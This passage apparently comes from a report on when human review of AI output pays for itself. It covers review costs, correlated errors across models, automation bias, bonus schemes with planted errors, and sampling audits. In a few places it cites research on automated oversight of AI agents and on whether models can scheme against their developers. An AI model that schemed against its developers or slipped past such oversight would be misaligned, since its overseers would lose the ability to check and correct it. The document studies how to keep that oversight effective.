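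GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases without help and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. If a review costs $50, the human check adds $19.60 per case for GPT-5.4 and $14.80 for Sonnet 5, a difference that a firm would miss if it compared only accuracy and model prices.

Human review costs less when an agent can tell which of its answers are doubtful, because people can skip more of the others. A developer can therefore reduce the need for reviewers without making its agent more accurate. The study also set a modest target, which allowed almost a quarter of the audits to fail.

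The time a reviewer should spend on each case changes more slowly than the error rate. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who searches steadily for an error should spend

κ × ln(q / q†)

minutes on each case, where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, q is the error rate and q† is the rate below which checking does not pay. With Lijo's figures of five minutes for κ and about 0.85% for q†, the best checking time is 17.8 minutes when 30% of drafts are wrong and 6.3 minutes when 3% are. A tenfold improvement in the AI cuts the cost of checking by only about two thirds. In both cases about 0.85% of all drafts still contain an error after the check, because the reviewer uses the improvement to save time.

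### When checking takes as long as doing

Let k be the cost of checking an output as a share of the cost of doing the work by hand, and let f be the share of outputs that a person has to redo. Ignoring the machine's own cost, a tool saves money only if

k + f < 1

*GDPval* counts the time experts spend reviewing a model's work. OpenAI measured how long each expert took to grade a task for the first time and added that to the model's running time. It assumed that the expert would do the whole task by hand whenever the model's version was not better than a human's. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the experts, but its version was better only 39% of the time. With review and rework, the average task took about 360 minutes instead of 404, a speedup of 1.12 times. GPT-4o's version was better so rarely that using it made the experts slower.

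As models improve, review makes up a larger share of the total cost. In the table, GPT-5's running time and OpenAI's average reviewing time stay fixed, and only how often the output is good enough to use varies.

| Outputs good enough to use | Average time per task | Speedup | Review as a share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.1 times | 30% |
| 70% | 235 minutes | 1.7 times | 46% |
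| 90% | 154 minutes | 2.6 times | 71% |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times | 96% |

The last row shows the limit Lijo calculates for GPT-5. A manager could exceed it only by reviewing less, and would be most tempted to do so when the model rarely makes mistakes.

OpenAI's method leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work, which makes the AI look worse by comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses 220 *GDPval* tasks to estimate how much value AI systems produce per unit of energy, treats work with and without AI more evenly. It counts checking when an expert works alone, and prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting when an expert works with AI.

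On average, *GDPval*'s experts needed about 27% as long to assess a deliverable as to produce one. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that the figure is close to 100% for much of the work police forces want to give to AI. With an older tool that produces a risk score, an officer can add facts the tool lacks and decide whether the score makes sense. A general-purpose model instead writes the analysis the officer would have written. To find a mistake in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out. In the formula, k is about one, so even a model that never needed correcting would save nothing.

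Their argument is strongest for omissions. An officer can check each sentence in a summary of 40 witness statements against the passage it came from, but has to read the statements themselves to learn whether the summary left out something important. *GDPval* doesn't refute this, because its graders compared the AI's work with at least one other finished version, which a reviewer in an office would not normally have. But many tasks are easier to check than to do. A programmer may need days to find the cause of a crash and only a minute to see that a fix works.

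How long a human check takes depends as much on the reviewer's knowledge as on the task. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked Norwegian news organizations what their human checks cost. At the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, AI writes short versions of finished stories, and the reporter who wrote each story checks its short version. An editor there estimates that the check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, while writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point.

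Another editor then spends a minute or two on it. Together, the two checks can take up to four minutes, about as long as writing the short version. But if the editor would have read a human-written version anyway, using AI adds only the reporter's checking time.

Nobody at Bergens Tidende timed this work, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research center. The explanation is still plausible because a reporter who has just finished a story already knows what the summary should contain. Office workers often have to check work on subjects they haven't studied. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday, in which employees spent nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on rework.

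Human checks cost more when a firm automates the original work too. Reporters at Bergens Tidende can check AI summaries cheaply because they still report and write the stories. If AI also wrote the stories, a reviewer would have to go back to the interviews and documents, which would cost much more.

### What firms have done and the reasons they gave

Meta says it is replacing human moderators because AI does the job better. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes Meta's claim that its new systems "consistently perform better than our current methods". Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also presents the tests of these systems as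 a way to enforce its rules more accurately.

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. Meta aims for AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. The number of reviewers may fall by less than 90%, because the cases left to people will probably take longer to review.

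Employees dispute that the change has improved moderation. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports that staff told the Guardian the change was a "mess", with some teams down to half their former size. They said the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

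Both accounts could be true. An average improvement of 13% can hide worse results in smaller languages, and Levi and colleagues also found that models did worse on videos not in English. Meta's figure compares AI with the company's previous reviewers, not with better-paid people who had more time for each case.

TikTok has also cut human moderators in favor of AI, and dismissed workers are contesting the cuts (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Dan Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affect hundreds of people as TikTok and Meta turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere. Lower wages could explain why a company would move work that people still do, while better AI cannot. A company might also move the work for other reasons, such as combining several offices.

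A firm can keep people involved but hire them abroad, as Waymo has done for its driverless taxis. When a car's software can't settle on what to do, it can request advice from a remote assistant, which it may then reject. CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) describes the attention Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines received around a Senate hearing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company wants a team that matches its global scale and provides service around the clock, and does not mention wages.

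Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. If every assistant earned $30 an hour, their work would cost 88 cents per ride. If half earned $5 an hour instead, it would cost 51 cents, and Waymo would save about $7.6 million a year. Both wages are assumptions. The saving would grow with the number of rides unless the cars came to need help less often.

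*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and that none of the six other companies it questioned uses overseas assistants. Messages between the cars and the assistants take 250 milliseconds when the assistant is overseas and 150 when the assistant is in the United States. Waymo also keeps the team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of crashes in the United States. Wages alone probably don't decide where these people work, or the other companies would have moved their assistants abroad too and Waymo would have moved that team.

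Others in the industry argue that human approval works badly or takes too long. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, says people asked to approve one agent action after another soon do it poorly. Hembree notes in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026) that Amazon also sells the infrastructure for running such agents, so it would benefit if customers stopped requiring approval for each step. Amazon's alternative is to limit what each agent can do, log its actions and hold the person who deployed it responsible.

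The software developer William Martin writes in *Human PR Review Is Next* (2026) that he no longer reads the code AI writes for him, for the sake of speed. Automated rules block common faults, several models review each change, and he writes the requirements and tries out the finished program himself. He accepts that some bugs will reach users, partly because AI can fix them quickly. He also regrets that programmers will lose what review taught them about their own systems. That loss would make any return to human review more expensive.

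AI companies have more output to check and better tools for checking it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that automated oversight could be cheaper or more effective than human oversight, and notes that software can watch AI agents continuously in a way that would be impractical or unacceptable for human staff. It also warns that a company able to oversee its research might still choose not to because of the cost. The paper recommends that companies record how researchers divide their time and look back at how well their oversight worked. These records would show whether companies are replacing human review with equally good machine checks or just reviewing less.

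None of these companies gives lower cost as its main reason. This is weak evidence against the price view, because a company that called its safety checks too expensive would invite criticism. Accuracy and cost can also favor the same decision. If Meta's AI does make fewer mistakes and costs less, both are reasons to use it under the keep-or-drop rule.

### When machine checks are expensive

In the study by Levi and colleagues, the cheapest model cost $25 and the most expensive cost $459, though the most expensive was slightly less accurate than the cheapest. Examining images accounted for more than 90% of GPT-4o's cost. Using only the text and transcripts would have cut the model's total cost from $419 to about $38 with the same overall accuracy score, but the Gemini models became less accurate without images.

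Firms can also spend a lot by repeating a cheap check. If three models each review a code change ten times at $1 a pass, the machine check costs $30, as much as half an hour of a programmer who earns $60 an hour. Having the programmer read the change might be cheaper if it is short.

Businesses may not cut back much when AI costs more. Anthropic estimates that they use it 0.29% less for each 1% of extra cost. If that also held over time, doubling the price would reduce use by 18% and raise the total bill by 64%. A firm that had replaced its reviewers with AI could then go well over budget. But the estimate covers much more than checking, so it is only a rough guide.

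A firm also has to know both prices to choose the cheaper check. CloudZero notes that agents' costs usually appear in the cloud-computing bill, while reviewers' time appears in payroll. In its survey of 260 finance leaders, 30% still reconciled their AI spending by hand. CloudZero profits from this problem, but the point weakens the price view's assumption that firms respond closely to relative costs. A department that pays for AI but not for reviewers might keep a human check that costs the company too much, or drop one worth its price.

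### Why two models can miss the same error

A firm could run Flash-Lite about 35 times for the price of one human review of a video, but extra checks improve quality only if they catch errors that the others missed. In the moderation study, all six models wrongly flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as involving drugs, alcohol or tobacco. All six also failed to recognize that a video of someone in a furry costume telling a story was for children. A seventh model of the same kind might not have caught these errors either.

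Models learn from much of the same public text, and developers train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The overlap was larger for models that shared a developer or architecture, and for more accurate models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. The paper also warns that models acting as judges may favor answers from models similar to themselves. A firm could therefore come to trust machine checks more just as the model checking the work began to make the same mistakes as the model producing it.

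*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how much the errors of models from different companies overlap, using GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, on a scale where zero means the errors are unrelated and one means they always move together. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result.

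If a group of n forecasters have equally large errors and ρ is the correlation between them, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction

(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

of the original error variance, a measure of how far forecasts fall from the truth. With three models and a correlation of 0.77, 85% remains. With three people and a correlation of 0.2, 47% remains. A panel of three models is therefore only slightly better than one, even when the models come from rival companies.

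A correlation between forecasts suggests that firms should measure what share of one model's coding or invoice errors another would miss before assuming that two machine checks are independent. The correlation does not itself show that share. The table uses the earlier example, in which 2% of cases have errors, each missed error costs $200 and a machine check removes half the errors. The firm now adds another machine check for five cents.

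| | The added model's misses are independent | The added model shares most blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining errors it catches | 50% | 10% |
| Errors left | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| What a human reviewer then saves per case | $0.60 | $1.08 |
| Highest hourly wage worth paying | $12.00 | $21.60 |

The added check pays for itself in both columns, since catching even a tenth of the remaining errors saves 20 cents. But when the models tend to miss the same errors, more are left for a person to find, so a reviewer is worth keeping even at a higher wage. A firm that wrongly assumed the models' errors were independent would drop a reviewer who earned $15 an hour and lose 33 cents on every case. The example again assumes that the reviewer catches 60% of the errors the machines miss.

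Firms can reduce the overlap in what their checks miss by varying more than the model. Martin gives one model only the changed lines of code, another the whole program and another only the specification. He also runs tests, which can reveal a fault that every model missed when reading the code. At the Norwegian newspaper VG, one model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for articles, and another checks them before a journalist does. According to Trattner, the checking model rejected about one in six attempts in October across the newsrooms that use the system. To learn how many errors both models missed, the newsrooms would have to count the ones their journalists found afterward and audit some of what the journalists approved.

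## Whether reviewers catch enough errors to be worth paying

Most of the examples so far assume that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in front of them. If the true figure is much lower, even a badly paid reviewer can cost more than they save. Reviewers also sometimes change outputs that were right, so the detection rate in the keep-or-drop rule should be a net figure:

net detection rate = (errors corrected − correct outputs spoiled) / errors in the system's output

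This rate can be negative, in which case the firm would have fewer errors without the reviewer.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

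A firm that already has the AI needs to know whether adding a person improves performance. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, outperforming people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

One of the studies tested both situations with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. The last column of the table follows from the published accuracy rates.

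| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −15% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 63% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird-watchers come close to the 60% assumed in earlier examples. But firms usually automate tasks that machines do well, which probably puts many reviewers in the same position as the people checking hotel reviews.

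These experiments may understate how useful reviewers are. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's advice. A reviewer who steps in only when something looks badly wrong would change fewer correct outputs to wrong ones. The averages also weight all mistakes equally, while a good reviewer might concentrate on the expensive ones.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task,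 whereas a reviewer who reads finished output usually works on the same part as the AI.

### Where people added accuracy

A fact-checking experiment shows more precisely which cases are worth a person's time. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recruited American adults online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and each correct answer earned them 35 cents and raised their chance of winning $20. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

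They first had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, and used the results to predict which ways of dividing the work would do best. They then tested several arrangements on new participants:

| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate, on every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
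| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Having a person review every statement was slightly worse than using the AI alone. People helped when the AI was unsure, and were right 62% of the time on statements it rated 50% likely. But when it rated a statement below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to copy its answer.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split, but this explains little of their poor performance. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their main mistake was overconfidence in what they had found themselves, and that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

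The researchers also projected what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access it judged 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. They predict that people shown its estimates would be right only 83.0% of the time, making a quarter more errors than the model alone. The best mix would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of cases. (Some of the model's errors were not errors. When the researchers examined 20 of them, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.)

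These figures give a rough estimate of when human review is worth paying for. Participants took about 47 seconds per statement, which would cost 39 cents at $30 an hour. With GPT-4o, sending a statement to a person reduced expected errors by about 0.05, so the person was worth paying if an error cost more than about $8. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the reduction is about 0.03, which raises the threshold to about $14 at the same wage.

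People can also help by knowing something the machine doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but access to patient information that the AI lacked improved it. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, although both often relied on the same information.

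People still improved the result in research, too. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of assessing whether findings in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams of people assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

### Errors that reviewers let through

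Unlike the fact-checkers and radiologists, who trusted AI too little, other reviewers show automation bias, which means they trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and following its advice when it is wrong. Researchers have found automation bias in aviation, monitoring work and medical diagnosis, though its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

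Professional training may not prevent reviewers from missing an AI's errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and did not work at all in another. The physicians had the information they needed to see that the classification was wrong, but did not use it to overrule the AI. When the treatment was useless, they did not notice that either. They had no clinical experience with the fictitious treatment, so they might do better with a familiar drug.

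Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. *AI Output Quality Governance*, an online guide for businesses, describes a 2025 experiment at the University of Mannheim in which 2,784 people reviewed data that AI had extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling and digit errors but only 31% of conceptual ones, such as applying the wrong rule or putting a figure in the wrong category.

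Better AI could therefore make the same reviewer less effective. Suppose a system gets 2% of cases wrong, half of its errors are conceptual and the rest are spelling or digit errors, and each missed error costs $200. A reviewer with the Mannheim detection rates catches about 57% of the errors and saves $2.26 per case. If the next version makes no spelling or digit errors but just as many conceptual ones, the error rate halves and the detection rate falls to 31%. The reviewer then saves only 62 cents per case, less than half the $1.50 cost of a three-minute review at $30 an hour.

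*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to expect the same problem when people review research done by AI. Developers train models on human feedback, which rewards work that looks correct to human judges. The errors that remain may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know where to look. Reviewers may also have to check much more work than before.

### Why better AI makes attention more expensive

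Reviewers who can find errors still need a reason to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that giving reviewers that reason gets more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, careful reviewers of a reliable system spend nearly all their effort on outputs that were already right. If careful work rarely changes the result, pay based on the result gives them little reason to do it.

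A simple model adds hidden effort to the keep-or-drop rule. As before, p is the system's error rate and L is the firm's loss from a missed error. Let c be the cost to the reviewer of checking one case carefully, and q the detection rate of a careful reviewer. A careless reviewer approves everything, so their detection rate is zero.

If the firm can see whether the reviewer is careful, it can pay just c for careful work, and the check is worth buying when c is less than p × q × L.

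If the firm can't see this, it might pay a bonus, b, whenever the final output is correct. A careless reviewer gets the bonus with probability 1 − p, because the system is usually right anyway. A careful one gets it with probability 1 − p + p × q. Being careful therefore raises the expected bonus by only p × q × b, and the reviewer will make the effort only if this is at least c. The bonus must be at least

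b = c / (p × q)

As p approaches zero, this grows without limit. The firm also has to pay the bonus on almost every case, including all the ones the system got right without help.

With c = $1, q = 0.8 and L = $1,000, the check is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.125% if effort is visible. At that rate, it prevents exactly $1 of losses per case. If effort is hidden, the check is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 4%. The table shows the costs with hidden effort, and its last column includes losses from errors that get through.

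| System's error rate | Losses a careful check prevents, per case | Smallest bonus that works | Average bonus paid per case | Firm's cheapest option, per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $64.00 | $15.63 | $15.38 | $31.38, with a reviewer |
| 4% | $32.00 | $31.25 | $31.00 | $39.00, with a reviewer |
| 2% | $16.00 | $62.50 | $62.25 | $20.00, without a reviewer |
| 1% | $8.00 | $125.00 | $124.75 | $10.00, without a reviewer |
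| 0.1% | $0.80 | $1,250.00 | $1,249.75 | $1.00, without a reviewer |

At an error rate of 1%, a dollar's worth of reviewer effort would prevent $8 of losses, but the firm can't see that effort and would have to pay almost $125 to get it. It drops the reviewer instead and accepts losses of $10 per case. If it could see the effort, its total cost would be $3 per case.

In the first two rows, the firm is better off with a system that errs in 8% of cases than with one that errs half as often, because keeping the reviewer attentive costs so much less. The Wharton summary accordingly says that firms may prefer a less reliable system, put off adopting a better one or use AI with no reviewer. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already shown in a theoretical model that a firm may invest less in an AI's reliability to keep its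 employee making an effort. In the example, the firm stops preferring the worse system once the better one's error rate falls below about 3%, because using the better one without a reviewer is then cheaper.

Workers who keep such jobs could earn more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) model investment projects in which AI and people do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay the worker more to prevent shirking.

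Higher stakes make review worth paying for at lower error rates, but the effect is smaller when reviewers' effort is hidden. With hidden effort, the break-even error rate is roughly the square root of c/L, divided by q. If a missed error costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, this rate falls from about 4% to 0.4%. With visible effort, the same increase in cost lowers the break-even rate a hundredfold, to about one error in 80,000 cases.

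### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

The example assumes the firm can't fine its reviewers. If it could, it could pay them $1.25 per case and, at an error rate of 1%, charge them $125 for each error they missed. Careful reviewers would pay an average of 25 cents per case in fines, leaving $1 to cover their effort, and the firm's cost would be the same as when effort is visible. But at an error rate of 0.1% the fine would be $1,250, more than a week's wages at $30 an hour. Few people would accept such a contract, and labor law often forbids it. The threat of dismissal works similarly, but it is equivalent to a fine no larger than the job's value to the reviewer.

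The example also ignores base pay, some of which a firm could turn into a bonus without spending more. But the $30-an-hour reviewer in earlier examples makes only $1.50 per case, and even all of that would be far short of the $125 needed at an error rate of 1%.

Real reviewers may care about doing the job properly, which would lower the necessary bonus. They may also respond weakly to money. In the Mannheim experiment, people's attitudes toward AI were a better predictor than financial incentives of how many errors they caught. The fact-checkers spent less time when the AI was certain, but this did little harm to their accuracy. The paradox therefore holds for reviewers who respond only to pay, but there is little direct evidence yet that firms drop reviewers because of it.

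Even reviewers with no psychological bias can be careless. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who weigh the effort of checking against what they personally stand to lose from a mistake. They find that small differences in skill can produce large differences in behavior. For example, if an error costs the reviewer $50, the AI errs in 4% of cases, and a careful check takes $1 of effort, checking is worthwhile only for someone who catches more than half of the errors, so a reviewer who would catch 51% checks everything and one who would catch 49% approves everything unread.

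Reviewers who overrate the AI put in even less effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows that a larger model can then make the combined work worse, although it would make the work better if people judged the model correctly. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate from 4% to 2%, but reviewers relax and catch 50% of errors instead of 80%. The share of cases with an undetected error rises from 0.8% to 1%.

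### Paying for errors caught

A more complicated bonus does not solve the problem if it still depends only on whether the final output is right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any such bonus the necessary pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. Their proof covers bonuses based on random spot checks, total accuracy or agreement with other reviewers. With a fixed bonus for each correct output, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For the more complicated schemes, they prove only that it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p increases a hundredfold but its logarithm only doubles.

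The firm can spend less by paying for corrections instead of correct outputs. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who gets $125 for each error they catch earns an average of $1 per case, just enough to cover the effort. The bonus is as large as before, but the firm pays it on fewer than one case in a hundred.

Paying bonuses for corrections requires someone to confirm each one, or reviewers could invent faults to earn more. Confirming a correction to a legal judgment or a medical recommendation may take as long as the original review. Bonuses could also become rare. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 160 cases a day would wait an average of nearly four months between bonuses of $12,500.

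Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors. The firm replaces a small share of the AI's outputs with ones it knows are wrong and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The ordinary test questions that data-labeling companies have long used don't have the same effect, because a reviewer who copies the AI passes whenever the AI answers correctly.

If s is the share of cases with planted errors, the reviewer will be careful when the bonus is at least

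b = c / (s × q)

The formula no longer includes the system's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of cases, the bonus is $25 and the average cost is $1 per case, however reliable the AI becomes. If each planted error also costs $5 to prepare, the scheme costs about $1.32 per real case, and review is worthwhile down to an error rate of about 0.16%, compared with 4% for a bonus on correct outputs.

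Airports use a similar technique. Software adds images of weapons or explosives to X-rays of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the threat was not real. This keeps screeners looking for things they would otherwise rarely see, and lets managers estimate how many the screeners miss.

Planted errors have to look like real ones, because reviewers who can recognize the fakes will check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes that people corrected in the past. Alterations are easy to produce in large numbers but may look artificial. Past mistakes are realistic, but a reliable system makes fewer of them. They also may not resemble a newer model's errors, so reviewers could become good at finding old kinds of error while missing new ones.

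Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and reviewers will miss some of them. In the example, they miss a planted error in one of every hundred cases. The firm has to remove these missed errors before the output reaches a customer, which is easy for a queue of invoices but harder when an agent acts as soon as someone approves its command.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data, combining planted errors with a method for choosing which items people should label. It cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% for the survey data and 70% for the protein data. The workers in these tests were simulated and responded to bonuses as the theory assumes, so the savings with real people could be smaller.

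Firms can also keep attention affordable by sending people only the cases where errors are likely. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time, but all its errors fall in a tenth of the cases, which the firm can identify in advance. The error rate in those cases is 10%, and the average bonus there is $12.25. Spread over all cases, the bonus is about $1.23, and the check still prevents $8 of losses. The Wharton summary similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything.

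### Losing a checkpoint while wages stay the same

If the firm in the example cannot observe its reviewer's effort, it drops the reviewer once the error rate falls below about 4%, even though wages have not changed and careful checking would still be worth the effort at much lower error rates. Someone who holds the price view could count the bonus as part of the price of labor, but that price would then depend on how reliable the AI is. Wage data alone would not predict when the firm drops the reviewer.

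This gives the most support to the view that firms will skip checking. Even when wages are low and errors appear at once, checking can be expensive if the firm can't tell whether the reviewer is paying attention. Catalini and colleagues' formula leaves this out.

The evidence is mixed on whether the errors that remain as automated systems improve will keep people in the loop. People improved accuracy when the AI's confidence was low or when they had information it lacked, so errors that firms can locate in advance may support human jobs for some time. People are least likely to catch rare errors scattered among high-confidence outputs, and paying people to look for them costs the most.

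A legal mandate for human review does not give reviewers a reason to look for rare errors. Some of the poor oversight Green found in his survey of government policies could come from reviewers correctly concluding that careful checking will almost never change the result.

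## Ways to keep people checking when it no longer pays

A firm that looks only at its own costs drops a reviewer when a check costs more (w × t) than the losses it prevents (p × d × L). To keep people checking beyond that point, the firm or someone outside it has to change one of these terms. The firm can check only the cases with a high error rate (p) or a high loss (L). Courts and insurers can make the firm bear more of L. Someone can also pay to maintain d, the share of errors that reviewers catch.

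### Checking a random sample

In the original example, a $1.50 check prevents only 60 cents of losses once the error rate falls to 0.5%. Checking a random 1% of cases reduces both the total cost of review and its benefit by 99%, so each check still loses 90 cents. A random sample used only to catch errors therefore fails the keep-or-drop rule whenever full review does.

Checking a sample of cases can still pay for itself because the firm learns about the error rate, p. If the firm handles 100,000 cases a month, checking 1% of them costs $1,500 and prevents $600 of losses, for a net cost of $900. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the firm loses another $900,000 a month until it notices. The sample is therefore worth having even if it helps the firm notice such a jump one month sooner only once in 80 years.

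To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit, a firm needs to check a number of cases equal to about 3 divided by that limit, and it must find no errors in them. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives this rule of thumb from an exact formula, which gives 59 cases for a limit of 5%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that this number rises to 119 if reviewers miss half the errors in the cases they check.

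Noticing a rise in the error rate takes more checks, because the firm expects to find a few errors anyway. The table assumes that the error rate starts at 0.5% and that reviewers catch 60% of errors. The firm wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| New error rate | Checks needed | Cost at $1.50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 3,000 | $4,500 |
| 2% | About 460 | $690 |
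| 5% | About 100 | $150 |

With 1,000 checks a month, the firm would probably notice within days if the error rate jumped to 5%, but it could take three months to notice if the rate doubled.

These numbers barely depend on how many cases the firm handles. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an outside assessment of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme against their developers. The reviewers worry that the capacity to check AI work is unlikely to grow as fast as the work. Sampling partly answers this worry, because about 3,000 checks can reveal a doubling of the error rate whether there are 100,000 cases or 100 million. But the number of errors that get through still grows with the number of cases.

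Sampling does nothing for the cases outside the sample. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for them:

error rate among unchecked cases = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors selected) / (1 − share of cases selected)

A random 10% of cases contains about 10% of the errors, so checking those cases leaves the rest as unreliable as before. If a single error could ruin a firm, and its reviewers check a random 1% of cases and detect 60% of the errors in them, the firm has a 0.6% chance of catching that error.

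### Choosing which cases to check

By the same formula, each check prevents more losses if the firm can tell where errors are likely. Suppose 2% of cases have errors, and the firm selects a tenth of the cases for checking that contains 70% of the errors. In the selected cases p is 14%, so each check prevents $16.80 of losses on average. The error rate among the other cases is 0.67%.

The firm could also keep reviewers for large invoices and let small ones through. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $1.50 check pays for itself when a missed error costs more than $500. Choosing what to check also helps within a document. When Lijo let an AI reviewer look up only one figure in a draft, it picked the one containing the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

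Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine targeted and random checks. People check every case in which the AI's confidence is below a threshold, and a random few of the rest. An error found among the high-confidence cases raises the threshold, which sends more cases to people, and an error found among the others lowers it slightly. On average, the share of errors that escape review is then within

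(1 / step size + 1 / spot-check rate) / number of errors

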